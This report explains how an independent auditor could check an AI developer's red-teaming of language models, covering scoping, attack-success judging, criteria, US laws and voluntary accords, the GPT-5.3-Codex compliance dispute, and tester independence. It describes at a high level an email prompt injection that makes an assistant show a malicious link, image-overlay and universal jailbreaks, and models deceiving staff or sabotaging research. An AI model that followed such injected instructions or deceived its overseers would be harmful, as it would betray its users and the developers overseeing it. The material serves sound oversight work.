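# Independent auditing of red-teaming procedures: what an audit of AI safety testing should check

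## What red teaming is and what it means to audit it

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or break its safeguards, to find weaknesses. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent harmful behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring user accounts. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-team their models before release and often describe the work in a system card, a document published with the model. In an audit of red teaming, somebody independent of the company checks that work. The auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reports whether the developer followed its own testing procedure and whether its public statements about the testing are accurate.

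*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

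### How an exercise runs

Developers organise red teaming into exercises, each with a scope, a team, a model version and a period. They set the scope first. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Microsoft, whose AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Testers start from a harm that could occur in the real world and work backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. They consider what the system can do and where people will use it. If a small model cannot read base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits, there is little point in attacking it with base64 instructions. A model that summarises patient records deserves more attention than the same model helping somebody write fiction.

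Testers then attack the model, either by hand or automatically. Working by hand, Microsoft's team found that an image-and-text model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the team laid the instructions over a picture. In the team's experience, crude tricks like this often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks. In an automated attack, one language model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and the attacking model receives a score, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 attacks on five models this way in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*.

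A judge, either a person or a model, must decide whether each attempt succeeded. Feffer and colleagues had too many responses to read, so they had a model grade each one on a ten-point scale and counted six or above as a success. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that the judge counts as successes, so it depends on the judge as well as on the system under attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that researchers often reuse criteria from earlier datasets or judge prompts without stating them.

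Testers record a successful attack that matters as a finding, which describes the weakness and rates its severity so that the developer can decide what to deal with first. A different team usually then takes over. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. For a language model, the fix is often further safety training on the prompts that got through, as *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes. The response can also be a new filter or an authorised decision to accept the risk. After a fix, testers repeat the attack to see whether the weakness has gone, and they should also check that the fix has not created a new one.

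The developer may repeat this loop several times before deciding on release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described much the same cycle of testing, fixing and testing again in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published in September 2026. The loop cannot prove that no failures remain because, as Spelda and Stritecky point out, nobody can try every possible input. Any statement about the untried inputs is therefore a prediction from a sample, and it rests on assumptions about where the remaining failures lie.

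### Attacking, measuring and checking

Policy discussions tend to conflate red teaming, evaluation and auditing. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen observed that people sometimes use the words as synonyms and sometimes use them to mean very different activities. "Red teaming" alone can mean open-ended probing of a system or a targeted investigation of a single line of attack.

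An auditor needs to distinguish between attacking a system, measuring what it can or will do, and checking evidence against criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation more broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations running them, which would include red teaming. It defines an audit much as this report does, as a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards.

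Bullwinkel and colleagues give an example of an attack on an email assistant that can illustrate all three. The assistant summarises a user's messages. A red teamer plays a scammer and sends the user an email containing hidden instructions, rewording them until the assistant displays a malicious link, which only has to happen once to show that the weakness exists.

Suppose an evaluator assembles 500 such emails, runs them through the assistant and finds that 40 produce the link. The attack's success rate on this set is 8 per cent, which the developer can compare with the rate for the next version.

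The auditor checks the developer's records against its written rules and need not attack the assistant. The rules might require the team to attack the version the developer intends to release and to retest every serious finding. The auditor uses the records to establish which version the team attacked and when, who graded the responses, and what happened to each finding. If the system card reports an 8 per cent success rate from 500 attempts, the auditor also checks that the logs contain 40 successes and that the team did not run 700 attempts and leave out 200. Even if the testing passes all these checks, the assistant may still be easy to trick. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to establish.

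In practice, red teaming and benchmarking can overlap. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that they are different, because a benchmark is a fixed test of harms that somebody has already thought of. Their team investigated a less familiar harm by connecting a language model to speech software and showing that the combination could carry on a scam in conversation. But automated attacks that use fixed lists of requests closely resemble benchmarks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An auditor therefore has to classify the testing by what the testers did, whatever the system card calls it.

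*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, cites earlier security researchers who warned against treating a red team as an audit. They feared that people who think they are facing an audit will share less about possible vulnerabilities. The worry also applies to audits of red teaming. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists self-censorship by employees among the risks of outside review, though it also cites evidence that staff sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told senior management.

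### Controls and claims

A control is any step meant to ensure that an organisation meets a requirement. Auditors separately check its design, meaning whether the step would work if everybody carried it out, and its operation, meaning whether people did carry it out every time. The American accountants' institute, AICPA (2019), includes both checks in its definition of an audit of a company's controls over financial reporting.

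A developer might require a safety manager to sign off the red-team report before each release. If the manager receives a two-page summary that omits unresolved findings, the control is poorly designed, even if every signature is on time. If the manager receives the full report but signs two days after release, the control has failed in operation, though its design may be sound. An auditor can judge much of the design by reading the procedure and considering what it could miss, but needs dated records from actual releases to check how the control operated.

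Homewood and colleagues make a related distinction for safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies say how they will manage severe risks. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. An audit of whether a developer followed its red-teaming procedure is mostly about compliance, but it must also examine the procedure's design, because a developer cannot violate a procedure that is sufficiently vague.

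The auditor can also choose between testing a claim directly and testing the process that produced it. For a published attack success rate, direct testing means recounting the results from the logs, regrading a sample of responses or running some of the attacks again. Testing the process means finding out who could exclude failed runs, how the team checked its judge, and whether anyone reviewed the figure before publication. Financial auditors combine the two. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American listed companies, auditors can do less direct testing of the accounts if they have evidence that the company's controls work, and they use what they find in the accounts to decide how much to test the controls.

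That saving probably only partly carries over to red teaming. A company's invoices resemble one another, so a control that works on a sample of them is likely to work on the rest. Attacks on a model vary far more, and a careful process can still produce a misleading number if the team chose a poor judge at the start. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to verify specific claims and also assess the practices behind them.

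### Why outsiders have reason to check

Much of the current criticism goes back to the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues. They examined 104 research papers and six public exercises on systems that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a report should contain. In every exercise, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. No developer decided to withhold its model, and outsiders often had difficulty telling whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every regulatory concern verged on "security theater". They acknowledged that they had only public documents to work from. The models are now far behind the state of the art, but later studies have found many of the same problems.

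Red teaming still has no settled definition. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it. Staff at outsourcing firms described simulated hacking, an employee of a technology company described assessing how both systems and users react, and a risk-management expert compared the job to content moderation.

Scoping also remains loose. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI red teaming with cybersecurity, where the red team and its host agree on written rules of engagement before anyone attacks. None of the 99 AI red-teaming papers it discusses reported such a stage, though papers are an imperfect guide to company practice. But a scope can be too narrow. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would reproduce any of four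 to five thousand listed sensitive terms. Such a test can be thorough and still miss every harm that is not on the list. Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the software, users and institutions around it.

A 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues shows that the instructions given to testers affect the results of red teaming. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the use of examples and whether harm was defined. They then changed only the instructions, keeping the attacking model and the method of attack fixed. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, which shifted them by about 1.31. Instructions with worked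 examples produced a success rate of 21.7 per cent, against 14.4 per cent without, although other features of the templates containing the examples may explain some of the gap. The attackers were language models, so the effects may differ in size for human testers. Even so, a low success rate partly reflects the instructions, and an exercise offers no assurance about harms that nobody asked the testers to find.

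Results also depend on who does the testing. In the exercises from the 2024 survey, crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task looked for harms that were quick to produce, which could leave harder ones untested. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Working closely with the developers can also narrow what testers try. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model drift towards the attacks those colleagues have prepared for.

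Red-team findings can also go unfixed. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' participants said that red teaming started only after the software was complete, and four placed it just before release, when a serious finding means delay. One tester recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day, that the defenders should win. Another was on a team that broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors; managers ordered the attacks to stop, and the defenders had no remedy. The study is based on 17 interviews, several of them with university researchers, so it cannot establish how common this is at the largest developers, but it does show that release schedules and managers can put pressure on red teams. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is merely a performance unless the organisation tracks, ranks and fixes its findings and verifies the fixes.

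Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then addressed. But outsiders seldom have enough information to tell whether a developer addressed a problem or only recorded it. NPR reports that system cards can give little detail on how testers reached their results. It also reports that six companies voluntarily pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because the pledge says "or", a company could keep it by working with an evaluator who tests the model without examining how the company tested it.

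### What the auditor examines

An audit of red teaming examines four main things. Documentation is the written procedure and the records of each exercise, which should let an outsider reconstruct what the testers did. Coverage is the share of relevant risks, attack methods and system configurations that the testing reached. Independence is the freedom of both the testers and the auditor to report bad news. Remediation is what the developer did about each finding, and whether a retest supports the developer's account of the fix. Documentation comes first in practice, because without records the auditor has little evidence about the other three beyond the developer's word.

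## Turning promises about testing into criteria an auditor can check

Before examining any records, an auditor needs criteria, meaning requirements precise enough that two competent auditors with the same evidence should agree on whether the developer met them. "We red-team extensively before release" is too vague, because one auditor might accept a week of attacks on an early version of the model, while another might expect months of work on the version that customers will use. Auditors draw criteria from the developer's own documents, law and published standards, but they have to rewrite most of this material before they can check anything against it.

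### What developers promise

Large developers publish safety frameworks and usually have more detailed internal procedures behind them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to running automated tests of dangerous capabilities on every covered model before deployment. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper research, such as red teaming by human experts, if it wants more evidence. OpenAI also promises outside testing of its safeguards if good testers are available and the company decides that the deployment warrants it. An auditor would struggle to find a breach of that promise in any records, because OpenAI itself decides whether the testing is warranted.

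System cards mostly contain claims about work already done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, reports two red-teaming campaigns totalling 3,526 hours. The auditor checks such a claim for accuracy. It needs less rewriting than a promise, but someone still has to define an hour of red teaming, including whether time spent on tasks such as writing up the results counts.

The auditor also has to establish which text was in force on the date of each release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Two months earlier the company had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so for a time an auditor could have drawn criteria from either document. If a public framework and an internal procedure disagree, the auditor should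 report the disagreement and normally take the criterion from the public framework, since outsiders rely on it.

### Law and voluntary commitments

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require independent safety audits of these developers when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

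SB 315 covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, these larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year. The Act also sets rules for the auditor's competence, finances and access to material. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

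None of these duties mentions red teaming. A large developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities, how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy, and how it uses third parties to test both, but it chooses the approach. If it writes in its framework that it will red-team every model in five areas, it is legally bound to do so, and the annual audit covers that duty. The auditor has no such duty to check if the framework leaves red teaming out. The Act also covers only catastrophic risk, broadly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so red teaming for frauds against individuals or encouragement of self-harm would usually fall outside it.

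The annual audit covers published claims as well as promises. The Illinois General Assembly put a ban on materially false or misleading statements in the same section as the framework duties, and the audit covers the whole section. The ban applies to statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A system card that overstated red teaming for biological weapons could therefore fall within the audit. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so the version on its website may briefly be out of date.

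The European Union's approach puts more weight on what a framework contains than a rule that only requires companies to follow their own frameworks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. An auditor would start from that framework and compare its passages on red teaming with the Code's requirements, to judge the framework itself, and with the company's records, to see whether the company followed it.

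Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the main commitments. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and an internal team to check those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and a board committee should oversee the whole arrangement. None of these commitments refers specifically to red teaming. The accord creates no legal requirements, and at 308 words, by the count in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, it has little room for detail.

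The dates were set in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company can therefore hire an auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

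The wording of these commitments would also make them harder to audit. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The September accord gave the auditor a different job, which was to assess whether the company's controls work. The companies also agreed only to "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, so a company whose committee met in March could still say it had aimed for January.

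### Standards

Published standards can fill some of these gaps. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, addresses red teaming most directly. Auditors following it list every model the developer built or modified during the audit period and check the list against training logs and deployment systems. They then confirm that each model in a sample went through adversarial testing before release. They also check that the developer holds regular red-teaming exercises covering attacks in several languages and in media other than text, and that it uses the findings to improve its input and output filters.

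These instructions are more specific than anything in SB 315 or the accord, but they still leave much to judgement. The Cloud Security Alliance does not define "regularly" in its instructions on red teaming, and an auditor has to decide what it means for a developer to have "properly mitigated" a finding. The instructions set no minimum number of attempts and no deadline before release. An auditor can take the topics from the guidelines but has to take the numbers from the developer's procedure.

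ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, deals less directly with testing. The Cloud Security Alliance lists it among the reports that auditors should collect, and tells them to confirm that earlier audits covered the model's training environment, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A certificate can be useful evidence that a company assigns responsibility and reviews its work in an orderly way, but it doesn't show whether the red team attacked the right version of a particular model.

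A newer scheme tests products more directly. In November, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a joint offering from AICPA and an organisation called AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that involves technical testing of AI agents and a retest every quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and has a commercial interest in such schemes. An auditor can easily check whether tests happen every quarter, and the tests would show how an agent behaved under the certifier's attacks, but not whether the developer followed its own red-teaming procedure. To check that, the auditor would need criteria drawn from the procedure.

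### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Unclear wording has already led to a public dispute over whether a developer broke its own framework. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its framework. It did so as a precaution, because its tests could not rule out that level of capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework requires at that level, and had therefore broken California's AI safety law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied.

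These safeguards are meant to protect against misalignment, the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. In the safeguards column of its requirements table, OpenAI requires this protection for models with High cybersecurity capability "for large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. In the risks column, OpenAI explains that a model able to get round its technical restrictions could undermine the company's control of other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

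OpenAI said in a note in the system card that its wording was ambiguous. It explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

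The Midas Project's reading fits the words better, because the condition about autonomy appears in the description of the risk but not in the requirement. The purpose of the rule gives OpenAI's reading some support, since a model that cannot act alone for long would find it much harder to cause a disaster in this way. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High capability in a tracked category. Taken literally, that includes GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI could answer that the entry concerns only models that have long-range autonomy, so it does not settle the disagreement.

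OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use did not operate in real time and would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. So if the requirement applied, that monitoring was not enough to meet it, by OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI's reading also leaves an auditor without a threshold. The company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on its experts' judgement and on substitutes such as the TerminalBench benchmark. The same system card reports that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested improved autonomy over long tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. An auditor could confirm that the Safety Advisory Group had considered the matter and reached a view, but would have no set limit to check that view against.

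OpenAI published its interpretation of the requirement with the model, almost ten months after publishing the framework. An auditor would want minutes or messages from before the release decision showing that the Safety Advisory Group already read the requirement that way. Without them, the explanation in the system card is weak evidence of what the rule originally meant. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework remains legally unclear.

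A similar argument broke out in July, when critics told Fortune (2026) that a model in use inside OpenAI appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical cybersecurity capability, the level above High. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The new version may prevent similar disputes, but an auditor would still have to judge earlier releases by the old one.

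### Rewriting a promise

A usable criterion specifies the model version, the time, the people, the scope and the threshold. The promise "We red-team extensively before release" specifies none of them. "We" could mean a specialist team or the engineers who trained the model. "Red-team" gives no list of harms or methods, and "extensively" gives no amount. "Before release" could refer to any version before the launch.

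Whether testing meets a criterion can depend on which version was tested. The red teamers in OpenAI's two campaigns worked with earlier models, beginning with GPT-5.2-thinking in December 2025 and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January 2026. OpenAI disclosed this and judged that the newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, would probably not change the results significantly. That is reasonable, since the main target was the Safety Reasoner, a filter that sits around the model. But OpenAI updated the filter's settings several times during the testing. These 3,526 hours of testing would not meet a criterion requiring tests of "the system to be released", though they might meet one requiring tests of "the filter with a recent model". Britain's AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.3-Codex itself for about ten hours.

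The same campaigns show why a criterion needs a threshold. In one, the testers found six complete universal jailbreaks, meaning attack methods that worked on all six harmful requests in a test set. OpenAI decided that these did not have to delay the release and that it would fix them later, citing the other safeguards around the model among its reasons. Without a written rule on which findings block a release, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI made this decision but could not call it a deviation.

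When a developer says it tests "extensively", the auditor can ask which internal rule lies behind the statement, and both can agree on the wording before anybody looks at the results. The auditor should not supply the missing numbers. Changing "extensively" to "at least 1,000 attempts" would create a rule that the developer never adopted, and a failure to meet it would reveal little about whether the developer kept its word. If there is no internal rule, the auditor should report that the statement is too vague to audit.

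Developers also have good reasons to keep some discretion, because nobody can foresee every model. Where they keep it, the criterion can apply to how they make and record the decision. OpenAI's conditional promise of outside testing could become: "For every model above the High threshold, the Safety Advisory Group records before release whether outside testing of the safeguards is warranted, its reasons, and which testers it approached." A company could meet this criterion and still decline outside testing every time, but an auditor could at least count the refusals and read the reasons.

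The worked examples from here on use an invented developer. Over the year under audit, it makes 12 releases and keeps records of 240 red-teaming exercises. Its procedure covers five risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, fraud, self-harm, and harmful actions by AI agents. The exercises produce 120 findings, and the developer rates 20 of them as critical. On its website, the developer promises that it red-teams extensively before release, but its internal procedure is precise enough for an auditor to derive the following criteria.

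| What the criterion settles | Criterion for the invented developer |
|---|---|
| Scope | For each release, the team completes at least one exercise in each of the five risk areas. |
| Version | Each of these exercises attacks the final version, which the record identifies by a unique code. |
| Time | The team finishes these exercises at least 10 working days before release. |
| People | Nobody who helped to train the model takes part as a tester. |
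| Threshold | The developer fixes every critical finding, and a retest before release shows that the weakness has gone. |

The scope criterion requires 60 checks because it covers five areas in each of 12 releases. The 240 exercises average four per combination of release and area, but the average would be the same if one release had no exercise on fraud and another had eight. The auditor therefore has to check all 60 combinations rather than rely on the total.

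Even these rules needed to be more precise. The developer's procedure originally required testing "at least 10 working days before release". A team that started testing three weeks before a release and finished one week before would comply if the deadline applied to the start of testing, but fail if it applied to the end. The criterion uses the word "finishes", so the deadline applies to the end.

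The term "final version" is harder to define, because fixing a critical finding may change the model. The hypothetical developer defines it as the version frozen for release, and after the freeze it allows only fixes for recorded findings. The 10-day rule applies to the original exercises. A retest can come later if it uses the repaired version and takes place before release.

Whoever assigns the severity ratings determines which findings the developer must fix before release. The developer must fix and retest the 20 findings rated critical but not the other 100, so changing a rating from critical to high removes the obligation to fix that problem before release. The auditor therefore needs the final list, the written definition of "critical", and the name of the person who applied it.

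### When the procedure itself is weak

A developer could meet every criterion drawn from its own procedure and still test badly. For example, it could promise one afternoon of red teaming for each release, do it on time and pass the audit. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described California's law as requiring little more than to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Penalties for breaking a framework may encourage companies to promise less. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

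This is a serious objection to an audit that checks only compliance. The remedy is to add an adequacy review, which Homewood and colleagues distinguish from a compliance review. An adequacy review needs a standard from outside the company, and the ratings by Stelling and colleagues are among the most detailed available. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion could range from zero, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider".

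The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33 and Cohere was last with 8. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the strongest commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion. An auditor can use that figure to weaken the defence that better commitments are impractical, because competitors have already made many of them.

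Comparison with competitors helps much less on red teaming. All 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on having a process, such as open-ended red teaming, to identify kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance. None scored above 10 per cent on using red-team findings to improve its account of how harm might occur. A developer could therefore match the best of its peers on both criteria and still promise almost nothing. The auditor has to judge the developer against the criteria themselves, and should explain that these are aspirations borrowed from older industries.

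The ratings have other limits as a measure of adequacy. They record whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed or the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings also change with the method. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 in these ratings, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. An auditor would do better to take individual criteria from the ratings than to repeat the overall scores.

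An auditor working inside the company can also assess more than the raters could. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of a process would require internal documents and evidence of whether safeguards work as intended. An auditor with the procedure and the exercise records has much of this material. A judgement of quality will still be more open to dispute than a check of dates and names, so the auditor should keep the two conclusions separate and state the standard used to judge adequacy.

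Suppose the invented developer retrains a model a week before release to fix a critical finding about cyberattacks. It retests the finding, confirms that the weakness is gone and launches on schedule. It has met all five criteria. But retraining can change a model's behaviour in other areas, and nobody has tested the repaired version for fraud, self-harm, weapons or harmful actions by agents. An auditor can judge this gap against the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, which tell auditors to confirm that a developer rechecks its security controls after a model update. The auditor would report that the developer followed its procedure, and that the procedure allowed it to release a changed model after repeating only one of its tests.

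## Independence of the testers and of the auditor

The invented developer bars anyone who helped train a model from testing it. This rule doesn't make the audit independent, because the auditor may have its own reasons to please the developer. Either kind of independence can exist without the other. A government team might be free to attack a model however it chose, but an auditor hoping for next year's contract might play down what the records show. Conversely, a scrupulous auditor might find that the whole red team worked for the executive in charge of the launch. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the testers were independent of the people who built the model and want it released, while readers of the audit have to judge whether the auditor was independent of the developer.

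### Who the red-teamers answer to

Developers do much of their red teaming themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised this in a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury argued that outside evaluators can offer more depth and breadth as well as independence. But outsiders often have less time and see less of the system, and a firm that depends on one client may be more afraid of upsetting that client than an employee with a secure job would be. The auditor therefore needs to look at how each team worked, whether the developer employed it or not.

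The table compares typical arrangements. Contracts vary, so the auditor should check each entry against the documents.

| What to inspect | In-house team | Contractors | Volunteer researchers | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | A manager at the developer | Their own firm, which answers to the client | Nobody at the developer | A public agency |
| Who chose them | The developer | The developer | Themselves, unless the developer invites them | The government, though the developer often has to agree to the test |
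| Pay and renewal | Salary, bonus and perhaps shares | A fee and the hope of more work | Nothing, or a reward for each accepted finding | Public money, but future access may depend on goodwill |
| Time and access | The most access, with a launch date as the limit | Whatever the contract allows | Plenty of time, but usually only the public product | Early access, often brief |
| Confidentiality | Employment contract | Non-disclosure agreement | Terms of use or reward-scheme rules | An agreement with the developer and rules on official secrets |
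| Who approves publication | The developer | Usually the developer | The researcher, unless the scheme's rules forbid it | The institute, often after the developer checks for secrets |
| How a bad result can disappear | A manager stops the exercise or narrows its scope | The client shelves the report | The developer rules the finding out of scope | The institute withholds it on security grounds |

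The red team's reporting line matters most when a finding could delay a release. An organisation chart shows who manages the red team, but the auditor also needs to know who sets its members' bonuses and who can halt an exercise. Past disagreements are better evidence of independence than the chart. Suppose a developer had 20 critical findings over 12 releases, but the red team never asked for a delay and no manager ever overruled it in writing. The auditor should ask the testers why, without their managers present.

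The auditor should read the payment clause in contractors' agreements closely. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement*, a general supplier contract not specific to red-teaming, allows a contractor to invoice only for services and deliverables that the company has accepted. This is a normal way to avoid paying for poor work, but in a red-teaming contract the auditor would want to know who decides on acceptance and whether that person also wants the model released. The prospect of renewal creates a similar pressure, even without a clause. The auditor can compare the firms that reported the most serious findings with the firms that the developer hired again, though with only a few contractors any pattern may be due to chance.

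Rewarding volunteers for each finding gives them a reason to report problems, but it favours weaknesses that a tester can find quickly and prove easily. Volunteers also usually attack the finished product, after the release decision. Their work can show that earlier testing missed something, but it cannot meet a criterion that requires testing before release.

Government institutes do not need the developer's money, but they may need its cooperation. They can also be short of time. The British institute had ten hours with GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 3,526 hours in OpenAI's own campaigns. Even an entirely independent tester may have had little chance to find much, so the auditor should report the tester's hours and access alongside any statement about independence.

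Confidentiality needs similar care, since some details of an attack are kept secret for good reasons. In an article summarised by its British counterpart, UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold material such as jailbreak details and datasets on weapons. The auditor can ask for the unpublished report and compare it with the published one. The published report can reasonably omit the wording of a successful attack on biological safeguards, but omitting the fact that it succeeded changes what readers believe about the model.

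To find results that the developer omitted, the auditor needs a list of exercises that doesn't come from the red team's files. The auditor can compile one from contractors' invoices, purchase orders and staff calendars. An invoice for an exercise with no report may have an innocent explanation, such as a cancelled product, but the developer should be able to document it.

The hypothetical developer's rule that nobody who trained a model may test it is simpler to check. The auditor compares the testers' names in all 240 exercises with the lists of people who trained each model. Suppose nine exercises broke the rule by including someone from the training team. In seven of these cases, an independent team had run another exercise on the same release and risk area. In the other two, there was no other exercise, so the developer released a model without any independent test in that area. The auditor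 reports all nine deviations but should give more weight to these two.

The rule excludes people who trained the model but not a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch. A developer could follow it and still let that manager choose the testers, set the deadline and edit the report. The auditor should report this weakness in the procedure's design separately from deviations from the procedure.

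### Threats to the auditor's independence

The international code of ethics for accountants describes several threats to auditors' independence, four of which apply directly to AI.

Self-interest is the most familiar threat to independence. An auditor may own shares in the developer, sell it other services or need its fees. The code requires extra safeguards when one publicly important client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years running. A firm that audited only large AI developers would struggle to stay below this threshold. Few companies train models at the largest scale, and the firm would need at least seven of them as clients, because six paying equal fees would each provide almost 17 per cent of its income.

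Self-review arises when auditors examine their own work. A consultancy that wrote a developer's red-teaming procedure has a reason to find it sound, and one that ran the exercises should not decide whether they were adequate. Developers will often be tempted to hire such a firm as the auditor because it already knows the system and has signed the confidentiality agreement.

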